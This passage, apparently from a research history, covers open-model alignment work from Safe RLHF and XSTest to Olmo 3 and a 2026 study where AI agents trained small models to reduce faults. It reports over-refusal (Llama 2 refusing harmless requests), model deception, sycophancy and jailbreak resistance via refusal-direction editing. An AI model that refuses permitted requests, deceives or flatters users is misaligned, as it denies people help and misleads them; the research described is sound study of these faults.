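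*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) reused 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and both of its trained scoring models instead of collecting new judgements. Later work addressed a theoretical gap in Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee that the finished model meets its safety limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge on the best solution. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model used during training, not only the finished one, to stay within the limits.

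### ChatGPT's release as a rival explanation

These studies followed soon after Alpaca, but Alpaca came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT. ChatGPT made refusals familiar to millions of people and made alignment seem more urgent. It may also have attracted researchers and money. These effects could have produced a surge of papers in 2023 even if Meta had never released LLaMA.

The papers mention both ChatGPT's popularity and the spread of open models. Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, by Bianchi and colleagues, begins with the public's interest in ChatGPT and similar models, but says that the "recent explosion" of open models after LLaMA made safety concerns more pressing. Ji and colleagues cite press reports about ChatGPT's risks. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, mentions ChatGPT's millions of users, but its immediate motivation was that people had noticed Llama 2 refusing harmless requests.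 New funding is a weaker explanation for at least two of the studies, since researchers on both XSTest and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs had grants from Horizon 2020, an EU programme that ended before ChatGPT existed.

Researchers also used ChatGPT and its successors as tools. Safety-Tuned LLaMAs used GPT-3.5-turbo to generate its refusals, and AlpacaFarm, BeaverTails and Safe RLHF used GPT-4 as a judge. Researchers with an open assistant but no access to these closed models would have had to pay people to do more of the work.

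Counts of alignment papers by month and by model could help show whether interest or availability was the main cause. An increase in research on older models such as GPT-J and Flan-T5 along with research on Alpaca would suggest interest, while growth concentrated in studies that trained or inspected the new assistants would suggest availability. None of the papers on these four projects gives such counts. Miller and colleagues' survey cannot supply them either, because they selected most of their papers on the basis that the research needed a model's weights.

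The newcomers Castricato described and the DPO team both did work that could have been done with models available before ChatGPT, which suggests that interest had been lacking. But Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca for particular qualities, and the most informative results in XSTest came from newer assistants, which suggests that the newer models mattered too. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT did more to increase the number of people working on these questions, while LLaMA and Alpaca did more to determine which models they used.

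### Open training pipelines and current work on small models

Researchers could download the weights of Llama 2's chat model, but they could not check its training data for the pattern that Röttger and colleagues suspected. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), most successful assistants came with little information about their data, code or training recipes. The Tulu 3 team released all three for their own assistants and reported what had not worked. Their preference data contained roughly 300,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

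Tülu 3 covered only the training after the base model. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced Olmo 3, which extended this openness to the entire process, including pretraining. The accompanying paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), says that the release includes every stage, every checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) and all the training data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model with 16 billion parameters, with separate checkpoints after pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

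Researchers now use these checkpoints to find out when a behaviour first appears. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, used the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of several Olmo models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, all downloaded without an application. Outsiders had no such checkpoints for text-davinci-002 when they mistook it for an RLHF model.

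Small base models are still appearing too. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, released on 30 November 2026 for researchers with modest computing power. Anyone who wants an assistant must still train these models to be one, as with GPT-J in 2022, but can now follow a published recipe.

Alignment researchers also still use small open assistants. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and failure to admit uncertainty. The agents worked on five open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, including Olmo 3 7B. An agent had up to 48 hours to repeat a cycle of proposing a training method, training the model for about 30 minutes on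 one graphics processor and seeing the model's test scores.

For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore counts as 0.75. They combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

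The best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had not seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

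The rules also prohibited training on outputs from a stronger model. Most methods instead used responses from the model being corrected. This avoids a problem with Alpaca, which had already absorbed some of text-davinci-003's training by imitating it. Some methods for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) edited the internal direction associated with refusing, which requires access to the weights.

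Most of these models are smaller than GPT-J, so size did not make the open models of 2022 unsuitable for this sort of work. Their knowledge and training mattered more. Chen and colleagues define deception as a model stating something it privately knows to be false, and GPT-J probably knew too little to be a good subject.

They also ran one experiment that outsiders could not have repeated. Claude Sonnet 5 designed about 2,400 training examples for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.
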